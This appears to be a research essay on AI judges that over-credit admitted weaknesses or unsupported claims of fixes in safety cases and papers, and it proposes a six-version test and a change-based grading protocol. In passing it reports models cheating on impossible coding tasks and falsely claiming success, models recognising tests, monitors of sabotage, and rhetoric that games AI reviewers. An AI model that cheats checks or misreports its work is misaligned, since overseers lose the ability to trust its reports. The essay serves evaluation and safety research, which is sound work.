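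An average can hide a serious flaw even when every score is correct. If the auditor had lowered one of its six scores from 4 to 1, as the rubric required for a contradicted record, the average would have fallen by only half a point. A minimum for each score is therefore important, and with such a minimum, a score of 3 instead of 1 can change the verdict. Liu and colleagues recommend that the auditor write only the findings and a fixed rule turn them into a verdict.

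*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in research reviewing. AI reviewers that raised concerns about a paper's integrity often still gave it a score high enough for acceptance.

### Could an admission have caused the leniency?

The judges were lenient even though nobody had admitted the wrong numbers or the other planted problems, and the students in the published examples had not pointed out their own mistakes. The flaws the judges reported may therefore have had little effect on the scores they gave, but these results are not evidence of admission credit.

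The distinction matters when a judge gives a high score to a report that does admit a weakness. Suppose that three judges read the monitor report, that 5 out of 10 is the right soundness score, and that each judge writes that the sample is too narrow for the conclusion. The scores are invented:

| | Bare version | Admitting version | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 5 | 5 | None |
| Second judge | 8 | 8 | It deducts too little for the narrow sample |
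| Third judge | 5 | 8 | It gives credit for the admission |

The second and third judges give the admitting version the same criticism and the same score of 8, so you need their responses to the bare version to tell them apart.

A judge that deducts too little can also make admission credit harder to detect. Haiku took off 2.63 points for five wrong numbers. If the authors had admitted those errors and Haiku had restored all those points, the score would have risen by only 2.63, less than the usual gap between two reviews of the same paper. The score could rise further if Haiku also rewarded candour in general. But a small measured effect could just mean that the judge had deducted little for the flaw.

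An admission could still affect any of the four steps. It might help the judge detect a flaw it would otherwise miss, or make the flaw seem less serious because the author appears to have considered it. When the judge combines its scores, points for honesty could make up for a low soundness score. The studies of planted flaws did not vary whether the author admitted the flaws, so their results can't separate these effects.

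The ordering agent's rubric suggests one way an admission could raise a score without persuading the judge of anything. If a rubric for the monitor report had a criterion for openness but none for the range of the test, a judge that noticed the narrow sample could record it only under openness. The report would then gain a point for admitting the weakness, with no deduction for the weakness itself.

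## What the error would mean for AI review of safety arguments

An AI judge that gives a research paper undue credit for admitting a weakness may help a weak paper get published, but the same mistake about a safety argument could help put a dangerous system into use. The size of this risk depends on how people write and check safety arguments, and on how well AI judges assess them.

### Safety cases and defeaters

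A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators often require one before they approve products such as aircraft or medical devices. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, describe a hierarchy with a main claim at the top, smaller claims that support it, and evidence such as test results at the bottom. (They use the term "assurance case", which also covers arguments about security and reliability.)

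The invented monitor report could be a small safety case. Its main claim is that the coding model is safe to use throughout the company. That claim depends on a smaller one, that the monitor catches sabotage in every kind of work. The evidence for the smaller claim is the 40 transcripts of bug fixes.

A defeater is a doubt that, if it stands, undermines a claim in a safety case. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a small drone has enough battery charge for its flight, with the defeater "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". The taxonomy also covers faulty reasoning. One example, which has the same fault as the monitor report, is the argument that a drone has enough power for an eight-minute flight because it completed two one-minute flights.

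Goal Structuring Notation, the most common way to draw safety cases, allows two kinds of defeater. A rebuttal is a counter-argument with its own support, such as a test in which the monitor misses sabotage in login changes. An undercutting defeater is a further fact that weakens the argument, such as all 40 transcripts being bug fixes. That limitation means the test can't establish that the coding model is safe, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

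### Answered doubts and accepted doubts

Engineers can't remove every doubt, so they need to record which ones they have answered and which they have accepted. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for this, based on a review of 46 papers. Each card has a status, such as "open", "mitigated" or "residual". Presumably, an open doubt still needs an answer, engineers have acted on a mitigated one, and a residual one leaves some risk. Separate fields cover the remedy, its reliability, its limitations and any remaining risk.

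One of their example cards concerns a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight. The claim is that the drone reliably identifies all nearby hazards in the air. The defeater is that its sensors sometimes disagree, which makes the drone switch between avoiding an object and ignoring it. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The card describes a remedy that stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun, and gives statistics from 50 flights in changing light. It also records that some aircraft can't use the remedy and that the drone may still miss an intruder, and it lists the status as "open".

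The remedy deals only with glare, but the card also mentions radar clutter and partial cloud. The engineers have therefore only partly fixed the weakness, and the claim about all nearby hazards still lacks support. A careless judge could see a named weakness, a remedy and some statistics, and conclude that the engineers had resolved the doubt.

An AI judge should treat "mitigated" as a claim that a weakness has been fixed and look for evidence of the fix, but treat "residual" as an admission that the weakness remains. Accepting the remaining risk may be reasonable, for instance if the drone flies only over empty fields, but the main claim must then allow for that risk. If the main claim still covers every flight, it is stronger than the safety case supports.

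Gohar and colleagues also warn about "defeater hacking", in which people omit, misclassify or selectively include doubts to make a safety case look stronger. A team could list twenty minor doubts, answer all of them and leave out the serious one. A judge that rewards discussion of weaknesses would make this tactic more effective.

### The argument for concern

The worry about AI judges and safety cases has four premises and a conclusion:

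1. AI judges will review safety arguments.
2. Safety arguments contain many admitted gaps.
3. AI judges give too much credit for admitted gaps.
4. No later check catches the mistake.
5. Therefore, people may approve unsafe systems.

### Will AI judges review safety arguments?

One reason to expect AI review of safety arguments is their length. Yu and colleagues note that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote prompts from those rules, and had four language models review safety cases and similar arguments from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 did best. But the models sometimes invented things or wrote comments too generic to be useful, and Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

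Those models are now old, and current ones would probably write better reviews. The experiment also can't show whether the models credited admitted weaknesses as if they were fixed. It measured only the coherence, usefulness and informativeness of the reviews, and a review could do fairly well on all three while making that error.

Another reason for AI developers to use AI judges is that AI systems may soon do much of the safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe. At first, people weigh the evidence and put together the overall safety assessment. Later, the agents increasingly do this themselves, and people review the results much as a funding body reviews the work it has paid for. The reviewers would then have far more to read, and using an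 AI judge would be an obvious way to cope.

The best objection is that a person will still have to sign off. In regulized industries, the company that builds a system prepares the safety case, and a certification authority decides whether to accept it, so an AI judge that only advises the authority can't approve the case itself.

That protects the public only if the person examines the argument rather than just relying on the judge's score. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work saying that, even without AI, reviewers who struggle to find the argument in a long document may check its presentation instead of its content. Reviewers are likely to rely on an AI judge most for these long documents, where they are least able to notice its mistakes. The first premise is therefore plausible if "review" includes advice that strongly influences a human decision.

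### How many gaps do safety arguments admit?

AI developers publish documents that serve some of the same purposes as a safety case, including system cards, which report a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. On September 9, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of the limitations of its alignment tests, which examine whether the model behaves as intended. OpenAI acknowledged that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also advised readers to consider the failures that remained, findings about the model's awareness of being tested, and the limits of monitoring.

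A clean test result supports a conclusion about ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way during tests and in ordinary use. That assumption is weaker if the model can recognise a test. Acknowledging this weakness doesn't fix it, so any conclusion that the model is safe in general use must still rely on that assumption or on safeguards that would work even if the model misbehaved.

The same update clarified which tests OpenAI had built after training the model. This is new information about the evidence, because a test that played no part in training is usually a better guide to how a model will behave in new situations. A judge could therefore have good reason to score the two versions of the system card differently, but it would have to respond to the new facts without crediting the new caveats.

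One system card can't show how common such gaps are, but writing them down is good practice. Anyone filling in a defeater card has to consider limitations and remaining risks for every doubt, so a thorough safety case will contain many acknowledged weaknesses.

Acknowledging a weakness is valuable because it helps human reviewers see where to look. That is a reason to reward the acknowledgment in a separate honesty score, but not in the soundness score.

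Many admitted gaps are also harmless. If a company uses a model only in English, it matters little that nobody tested the model in French. The second premise is therefore true but too broad, because only gaps that affect the conclusion are a concern. A well-organised safety case makes those gaps easier to find because it links each defeater to the claim it threatens.

If AI agents write the safety case, false claims that a weakness has been fixed could be a bigger problem than admitted weaknesses. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The test conditions were extreme and both models have successors, but an agent that can't close a gap in a safety case faces a similarly impossible task.

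### How well do AI judges assess safety research?

The third premise is the least certain. In other fields, plain caveats have had small or mixed effects on scores, and unsupported claims of success have earned a lot of credit in some experiments and none in others. No published study seems to have compared a judge's scores for the same safety argument before and after adding only an admission or a claim of a fix. The closest research measures how often AI judges agree with experts, but judges and experts can disagree for many reasons besides this error.

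*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's preference on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts.

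The expert figure is rough. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the team compared scores from different people. On the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full, agreement was 83%, but these were selected as clear cases. When researchers individually scored proposals from the same prompt, before any discussion, they agreed only 53% of the time. The models also worked without a partner, so the gap between 60% and 77% is partly one between people who had discussed the proposals and a model that hadn't.

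Part of the models' difficulty came from a bias towards proposals that answered their prompts well. Each proposal responded to a prompt, such as a request for research to help anticipate new kinds of attack. Baig and colleagues told the researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, and gave the models the same rubric. The models' explanations still relied on the prompt in 42% of the pairs in which both proposals had the same prompt, compared with 5% of the other pairs.

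| Pairs of proposals | Number | Fable 5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92 | 60% |
| Written for different prompts | 74 | 69% |
| Written for the same prompt | 18 | About 23% |

The last figure is unpublished but follows from the other two if they come from the same runs. It corresponds to about 4 correct answers out of 18, so Fable 5 would have done better by guessing. When the team removed the prompt, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points, but that is only about three pairs, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

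This bias could be related to claim credit. "We have addressed this" directly answers a question a reviewer is likely to ask, and a judge that rewards responsiveness might reward it even when told not to. But TASTE didn't test this. Its proposals are plans for future research, and the two in each pair differ by far more than a sentence.

Most of the other models did no better than guessing. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so these results don't provide a reliable ranking of the models. They suggest that skill in other areas doesn't guarantee this kind of judgment.

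AI judges can also be rigid. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models as judges of safety. The judges could learn from new information but were unlikely to change their evaluations when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing views. If judges of safety cases are equally rigid, admitting a weakness may have little effect on their scores, which would count against the third premise. But such judges might also fail to credit a real fix, or fail to follow an instruction not to give credit for an admission.

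### Objections that an argument has already answered

Many safety arguments depend on reasoning that no experiment can settle. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of such reasoning. The largest, LMCA, measures how well a model rates arguments. The others measure whether its beliefs are consistent and how well it reasons about decision theory. A score of 0 on the index corresponds to guessing. In August 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

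A perfect model would not score 100, because human ratings of arguments contain some noise. Cooper and colleagues estimate that it would score about 85 on LMCA and close to 100 on the other two tests. LMCA has a weight of 60% and the others have 20% each, so the ceiling is:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. This is a more hopeful picture than TASTE gives, possibly because rating a single argument is easier than predicting which research will be useful.

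LMCA is also relevant because its raters must decide how much an objection still matters when the author has already considered it. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of LMCA. Each item has a text that defends a position and a critique of that text. Human experts rate how central the attacked claims are to the position and how strongly the critique refutes them, both from 0 to 1. Multiplying the two ratings gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. If a critique completely refutes a claim that a quarter of the argument depends on, the result is 0.25.

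Under the rubric, a critique is weaker if its point is "priced in", meaning fully compatible with the position and obvious to anyone who would write it. For example, "This policy could have other downsides" is priced in because everyone knows that policies can have downsides.

Cooper and colleagues also discuss a defender of utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. If the defender limits the theory to finite amounts of good, an objection about infinite amounts becomes almost irrelevant. If the defender explicitly addresses the theory's counterintuitive advice, a brief objection to that advice becomes weak. Limiting the theory fixes the first problem, but addressing the advice fixes the second only if the defender gives a reason and doesn't just mention the problem.

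Suppose a critic of the monitor report points out that all 40 transcripts were bug fixes. If the report admits that its sample is narrow, a rater might treat the critique as already accounted for and give it a low score. That would be a mistake, because the narrow sample undermines the conclusion about the whole company whether or not the report mentions it.

Even experts can find it hard to apply this rule. One text in the dataset argues that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. A critic replies that people have a right to choose where they live. Four raters gave this critique overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. They disagreed about how far the point had already been taken into account, and they still disagreed widely after hours of discussing this and other critiques.

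The rule makes sense for rating critiques, because a critic who repeats what the author has already conceded adds little. But it would mislead a developer who used the ratings to measure how sound a safety argument is. Suppose a developer asks an AI critic for objections, has a judge rate them, and treats low ratings as a sign that the argument is strong. The critic would get little credit for raising any gap the authors had already admitted, so each admission would make the argument look stronger, even if the judge applied its rubric without bias.

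Judges can also accept a reply because it sounds familiar. One text in the dataset tries to derive a moral duty from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This type of objection is standard, but it fails here because the premise only reports what someone believes. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a judge of a safety case faces the same task whenever the authors reply to a doubt with an argument instead of a test.

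### Would a later check catch the mistake?

A safety case is rarely the only protection, because people can also test the system itself. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case where such testing worked. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received early access to the model on October 26, 2026, and tested one version without the separate filters that normally screen for dangerous biology. This version rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening, although earlier models had refused them in similar tests.

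After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the benchmark. This resolved the problem because the system changed and an outside team tested it again. The process took less than three weeks from first access to SecureBio's final report. If OpenAI had only claimed to have addressed the problem, and an AI judge had believed the claim, the second test would have exposed the mistake.

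Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the case was not a near miss. Because the retest used the same benchmark, it is also weaker evidence about other kinds of request. Still, the case shows that the fourth premise is false as a general rule.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that such checks will work less well for the most serious risks. Nobody can safely release an advanced AI system into a situation where it could do great harm just to see whether it does, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They must then judge how much the results reveal about the real system. In most sciences, later results expose mistakes in such judgments. Here, an overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

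Several checks may also share a weakness. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that all support the safety of a new system but depend on the same assumption about how AI agents behave. To use invented numbers, suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the shared assumption has a 20% chance of being false, and all ten papers fail when it is, that chance is at least 20%. Admitting the assumption in every paper would leave the risk unchanged, but a judge that read the papers one at a time might give credit for candour ten times. A second AI judge with the same bias would add little protection.

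The argument about advanced systems is partly a forecast. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. How much later checks help depends on the gap. The company with the monitor could close its gap by running more tests before it lets the coding model change the login system. The gap OpenAI admits, about behaviour across settings, is much harder to close, because no set of tests can cover every setting.

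### From a lenient score to an unsafe system

Even if all four premises hold to some extent, the error changes a decision only when it raises a failing score to the pass mark or above. If a safety argument needs 7 out of 10, a rise from 6 to 7 could get it approved, but a rise from 3 to 4 would not.

In an invented example, AI judges review 200 safety arguments, and 20 of these have a gap that should prevent approval. A judge without the error would reject 15 of the 20 and miss the problem in the other 5. Now suppose that undue credit for admissions and claimed fixes lifts 4 of the 15 past the pass mark. The result depends on the later checks:

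| Later checks | Extra unsafe systems approved because of the error |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers catch half, and tests catch half of the rest | 1 |
| Human reviewers follow the judge's score, and tests catch half | 2 |
| Human reviewers follow the judge's score, and tests can't measure the problem | 4 |

Nobody knows the real numbers, and the 4 could be 0. Admission credit and claim credit also may not be a judge's most dangerous failings. In the example, the judge passed 5 other unsafe systems because it missed the gap or treated it as minor, and it would have passed them regardless of what was written about the gap.

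## How to test a judge for the error

To replace the invented numbers in that example with real ones, a team would first have to measure how much credit a judge gives for an admission or a claimed fix. It could apply the same-evidence, same-conclusion test by taking documents with known weaknesses, making several versions of each, and comparing the judge's soundness scores. The six-version design below is a proposal that borrows from published experiments, and all its results are invented.

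### Six versions of each document

| Version | In the monitor report | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | States that engineers tested 40 transcripts, all of them bug fixes | Weak |
| Neutral text | Adds "We stored this sample as text files" | Weak |
| Admission | Adds "We acknowledge that this sample is narrow" | Weak |
| Unsupported claim of a fix | Adds "We have addressed concerns about narrow sampling" | Weak |
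| Real fix, unmentioned | Reports a test on 400 transcripts from every kind of work, in which the monitor caught 396 acts of sabotage | Repaired |
| Real fix, mentioned | Reports the larger test and adds "We have addressed concerns about narrow sampling" | Repaired |

All the added sentences have seven words and go in the same place, so neither length nor position can explain a difference in their effects. The neutral sentence is a control, like the placebo message in the coding experiment. The original must already state that all 40 transcripts were bug fixes, because otherwise the admission would give the judge a new fact.

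A fix is "unmentioned" if the report gives the new results but never points out that they repair a weakness. Leaving out the results would make the test unfair, since a judge that sees only the report couldn't know about them.

Fixing a weak document takes a lot of work because somebody has to run the missing tests. Starting with a strong document and weakening it is easier. If engineers have already tested all 400 transcripts, the team can create the weak version by reporting only the results for the 40 bug fixes, and use the original, with its real data, as the repaired version.

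Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, used a language model to break the link between results and conclusions in published AI papers. For example, a claim that a system beat certain earlier methods became a claim that it beat all existing models. They also made harmless edits for comparison, such as switching to British spelling. The faulty logic had no significant effect on the reviews that AI systems of the time wrote, so a team can't assume that a judge will notice a real change in the evidence.

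### Calculating the credit

The test has three main measures:

- Admission credit is the score of the admission version minus the score of the neutral version.
- Claim credit is the score of the version with an unsupported claim minus the score of the neutral version.
- Sensitivity to a real fix is the score of the version with an unmentioned fix minus the score of the original.

The last measure uses the original because neither version has an added sentence. Suppose that a judge gives these average scores out of ten:

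| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 |
| Neutral text | 5.1 |
| Admission | 5.6 |
| Unsupported claim of a fix | 6.2 |
| Real fix, unmentioned | 5.3 |
| Real fix, mentioned | 6.6 |

Admission credit is 5.6 − 5.1 = 0.5, claim credit is 6.2 − 5.1 = 1.1, and sensitivity to a real fix is 5.3 − 5.0 = 0.3. Writing one false sentence would therefore raise a paper's score from this judge almost four times as much as testing the monitor properly would.

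The sentence about narrow sampling raises the judge's score by 1.3 points when it is true (from 5.3 to 6.6) and by 1.2 when it is false (from 5.0 to 6.2). The higher score would be fair if the judge had overlooked the new tests in a long document and the sentence prompted it to look for them, but then the score would rise only when the judge found them.

The admission credit could also be negative, which would mean that the judge punishes candour.

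### A judge that gives everything the same score

The third measure identifies a judge that gives every document the same score, because that judge's score would not rise after a real fix. A judge therefore does well only if it gives little or no credit for acknowledging a weakness and clearly raises the score when the weakness is fixed.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, found a judge that came close to this. Their benchmark, SciStyleBench, contains 600 research ideas from conference papers, each in 15 versions written by a language model. Some versions change only the style, for example to be longer or more confident. Others remove the supporting detail, introduce a logical flaw or add useful content. Judges scored all 9,000 versions in each of three settings: without other literature, with abstracts from the same field, and with abstracts chosen for that idea.

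| Measure | Meaning | Average for four general-purpose judges |
|---|---|---|
| Style Bias Index | Average size of the score difference between a restyled version and a simple paraphrase | 0.566 |
| Substance Recognition Rate | How often the version with better substance gets the higher score | 50.4% |
| Adversarial Win Rate | How often a plainly written strong version beats a weak one in persuasive language | 55.4% |

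OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had a Style Bias Index of only 0.078 on abstracts from the same field, but it scored 0% on both other measures. Ties count as failures on those measures, so a judge that gives everything the same score gets 0% rather than 50%.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small, old model, strongly affects the averages in the table. Without it, they would be about 0.43, 62% and 70%, so the other three judges recognised good substance more often than the four-judge averages suggest.

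The Style Bias Index also ignores whether a change in style raised or lowered the score, so random variation can't cancel out. A judge with no style preference, but whose scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of half a point, would have an index of about 0.56, almost exactly the published average. Admission credit and claim credit keep their signs, so random rises and falls tend to cancel across many documents.

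Ji and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by asking judges to think about style before scoring, but this barely helped. A separate model trained to identify the style and warn the judge about it raised the two recognition rates to 75.9% and 89.9% but reduced the Style Bias Index only to 0.501.

### General leniency

A lenient judge gives weak work high scores whether or not the authors admit its weaknesses. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, measured this leniency with 1,099 research proposals extracted from papers submitted to ICLR. The proposals describe a hypothesis and the planned experiments but leave out the results. Based on the scores of ICLR's human reviewers, 458 have low soundness and 641 high soundness. Twelve language models had to sort them into the same two groups.

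| Prompt | Low-soundness proposals rated high | High-soundness proposals rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Strict ("low" unless the plan is clearly rigorous) | 19.9% | 36.2% |

The strict prompt stopped most of the undeserved approvals but also rejected most of the good proposals. Under it, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

The human reviewers had read the full papers, so some of their low scores may reflect problems that the proposals don't show. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results. With the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound. The models did detect some flaws. When the team replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

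These results can't be due to models giving credit for acknowledged weaknesses. The benchmark includes limitations that authors acknowledged in their papers, but the models saw only the hypothesis and the experiments. An easy follow-up would be to show the models those limitations too, after experts remove any that contain new facts about the plan.

Leniency cancels out in the six-version test, because a judge that adds two points to every version leaves the differences between them unchanged. The exception is near the top of the scale, where a judge that gives the original 9.5 out of 10 can score another version at most half a point higher. The team should therefore run a small pilot and change the scale or the rubric if most scores are close to the maximum.

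Making a judge stricter may not make it less sensitive to wording. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two language models rewrite 120 ICLR submissions while trying to keep the scientific content the same. In one pair of rewrites, one version emphasised the evidence and the other played it down. Other rewrites changed features such as how boldly the submission claimed to be new. Five AI reviewers then rated every version from 1 to 10.

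A lower average score isn't evidence that a judge has stopped giving credit for wording. A strict prompt that told reviewers to demand concrete evidence and not to reward presentation for its own sake lowered the average rating of the rewritten papers from 6.30 to 4.93. But the gap in ratings between versions that emphasised the evidence and versions that played it down was 0.72 points with the strict prompt, compared with 0.46 with the standard one. The effect of strictness varied between reviewers, so this doesn't show that strict prompts generally make the problem worse.

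The experiment is also a reason not to use an overall rating in the six-version test. Describing a paper's scope more narrowly lowered its overall rating by an average of 0.29, mainly because the reviewers thought it contributed less, which should not affect a soundness score.

### How many documents the test needs

The answer depends on the smallest effect worth detecting and on how much the difference between two versions varies from one document to the next. For a paired comparison, the usual approximation is:

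number of documents = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction when there is no effect. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size if it exists. To detect a difference of 0.3 points when the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2, the team needs:

((1.96 + 0.84) × 1.2 ÷ 0.3)² = 11.2² ≈ 125.4

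That rounds up to 126 documents, or 756 scores if the judge grades each of the six versions once. The documents should have different weaknesses and come from different authors, since testing 126 variations on the monitor report would show little about how the judge grades other work.

An effect of 0.3 is a reasonable size to look for because several average effects of rewriting in the experiment by Li and colleagues were about that large. The standard deviation of 1.2 is an assumption. In their data, changes in the soundness score had standard deviations between 0.23 and 0.48 on a scale from 1 to 4, equivalent to about 0.7 to 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. These figures seem to average several rewrites of each paper, so single comparisons may vary more, and the team should estimate the variation in its pilot.

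The required number rises quickly for smaller effects. Detecting 0.15 points instead of 0.3 would take about 500 documents.

With 126 documents and the assumed variation, the 95% interval extends about 0.21 points on either side of each result. The invented judge's admission credit would be between 0.29 and 0.71, its claim credit between 0.89 and 1.31, and its sensitivity to a real fix between 0.09 and 0.51. The team could therefore be fairly confident that the judge gives more credit for an unsupported claim than for a real fix.

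A team testing a judge shouldn't choose documents because the judge has just given them unusually low or high scores. When Li and colleagues emphasised the evidence, papers initially rated between 1 and 3 rose by an average of 1.05 points, while those initially rated between 8 and 10 fell by 0.19. They acknowledge that part of this pattern may be regression to the mean. If the team wants documents with middling scores, it should use one set of scores to choose them and a new set to measure the effects.

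### Showing that a judge does not make the error

A judge may give credit for admissions even if the result isn't statistically significant, because the test may be too small to detect it. To show that the credit is negligible, the team needs an equivalence test. The team chooses a margin in advance, such as 0.3 points in either direction, and checks whether the data rule out anything larger. If the true credit is zero and the standard deviation is again 1.2, this takes about 138 documents for 80% power.

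An early study of AI reviewing used both kinds of test. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, had GPT-4o damage 508 accepted ICLR papers by exaggerating their contribution, hiding important details of the method or adding typos, and then review them. Hiding the details changed the average soundness score by less than 0.01, and the equivalence test confirmed that the change was negligible. That would be the right result if the edit had been an admission of a weakness, but it was a failure here because the missing details should have lowered the score.

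Whether a judge passes the equivalence test depends on the margin. The study allowed 0.5 points on the scores from 1 to 4 and one point on the overall rating from 1 to 10. With a one-point margin, the invented judge would pass despite its admission credit of 0.5. It would be better to base the margin on how people use the score, since even 0.3 points could change many decisions if many documents fall just below the pass mark.

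The same study includes a possible example of claim credit. GPT-4o also acted as a senior reviewer, reading each paper together with human reviews and the authors' reply. In one case, it identified the typos that the team had added but treated them as corrected because of the reply, and it gave a higher score even though the typos were still in the paper. The senior reviewer scored damaged papers up to 0.48 points higher on average, possibly because GPT-4o preferred text it had written itself. A neutral version written by the same model would have helped separate that preference from the effect of the damage.

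### Repeated grading, updates and order

A judge can give different answers to the same question. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two older OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. It took 11 repeats for the majority verdict to match that of all 50 with 95% probability. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which are difficult to judge, but the versions in the six-version test are even more alike.

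Repeated grading reduces this noise and so can reduce the number of documents needed. Suppose random variation in single scores has a standard deviation of 0.6 and accounts for half of the variance in the differences. If the judge grades each version five times and the team uses the averages, the standard deviation of the differences falls from 1.2 to about 0.93, and 76 documents are enough. That takes 2,280 scores instead of 756, so it makes sense only if documents are harder to prepare than scores are to collect. The five scores for one version still count as one result because they come from the same document.

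Repetition does not remove a judge's bias. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays at least three times each. One or two gradings were enough to make a model's scores consistent, but repetition did not make them as accurate as trained people's scores. This is useful for the six-version test, because averaging repeated scores removes the noise but keeps any credit the judge gives for admitting a weakness.

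The judge must also stay the same throughout. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and every change of version shifted the scores, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. On a ten-point scale, that would be 1.3 points, more than the invented judge's claim credit. If the team graded all the originals before an update and all the admissions after it, the shift in scores could look like admission credit. The team should use the same model version throughout and grade the six versions in random order, each without the others in context.

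The team could also show the judge two versions side by side. This might reveal a preference too small to change a score, but unlike ordinary grading, it would show the judge exactly which sentence differs. The judge should be able to return a tie, since that is the right answer for the neutral and admission versions. Each pair also has to appear in both orders. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 72% of the questions. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested were much less sensitive to order, but swapping it is an easy precaution.

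### What people need to check

You can't tell from the scores alone how much a real fix should be worth. The invented judge added 0.3 points for the larger test of the monitor, which would be reasonable for a minor repair but far too little for one that settles the main doubt. So, as with planted errors, experienced people should score a sample of the versions, and nobody should see two versions of the same document.

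If the human graders add three points for fixing the weakness, the judge gives the fix far too little credit. If they also add half a point for admitting the weakness, the judge may have learned this from people, but crediting the admission is still an error, because human scores are a guide only to how much a fix is worth.

Before the judge grades anything, other experts should compare the versions and confirm that the four weak versions have the same evidence and conclusion, that the admission adds no new information, and that the repaired versions remove the weakness. Doing this before there are any scores keeps them from excluding a document because of an inconvenient result.

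Such checks matter most when a language model has rewritten the text. According to Ji and colleagues, human annotators validating SciStyleBench found that 93.1% of the sampled rewrites kept the original substance, but only 87.5% of those that combined a grand vision with claims of novelty and practical value did. A judge that changes its score for one of the other 12.5% may be right to do so, because the content changed. Adding a single sentence instead of rewriting the text avoids most of this risk, because a program can confirm that the rest of the document is identical. The experts can then spend most of their time on the repaired versions, where the evidence is supposed to change.

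## Grading protocols that credit only changes

A team whose judge fails the six-version test can look for a better judge or change the judge's task. The team can ask the judge what has changed about each weakness, instead of how sound the report is, and then compute the score with a fixed rule.

### The procedure

1. List the weaknesses before reading the authors' response. Give each one a weight, and mark it as critical if it would make approval unsafe on its own.
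2. Write down what evidence would close each weakness.
3. Have the judge find and quote the change that closes the weakness. A passage that only discusses the weakness doesn't count.
4. Check the change with a tool where possible, for example by recalculating a figure or rerunning a test.
5. Assign each weakness a state, such as "admitted", "planned for" or "fixed".
6. Calculate the verdict from the states with a fixed rule.
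7. Score honesty separately.
8. Send disputed items to a person.

The judge should consider one weakness at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments to avoid halo effects, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. If a judge grades the whole report at once, a careful-sounding admission could raise the marks for other qualities in the same way.

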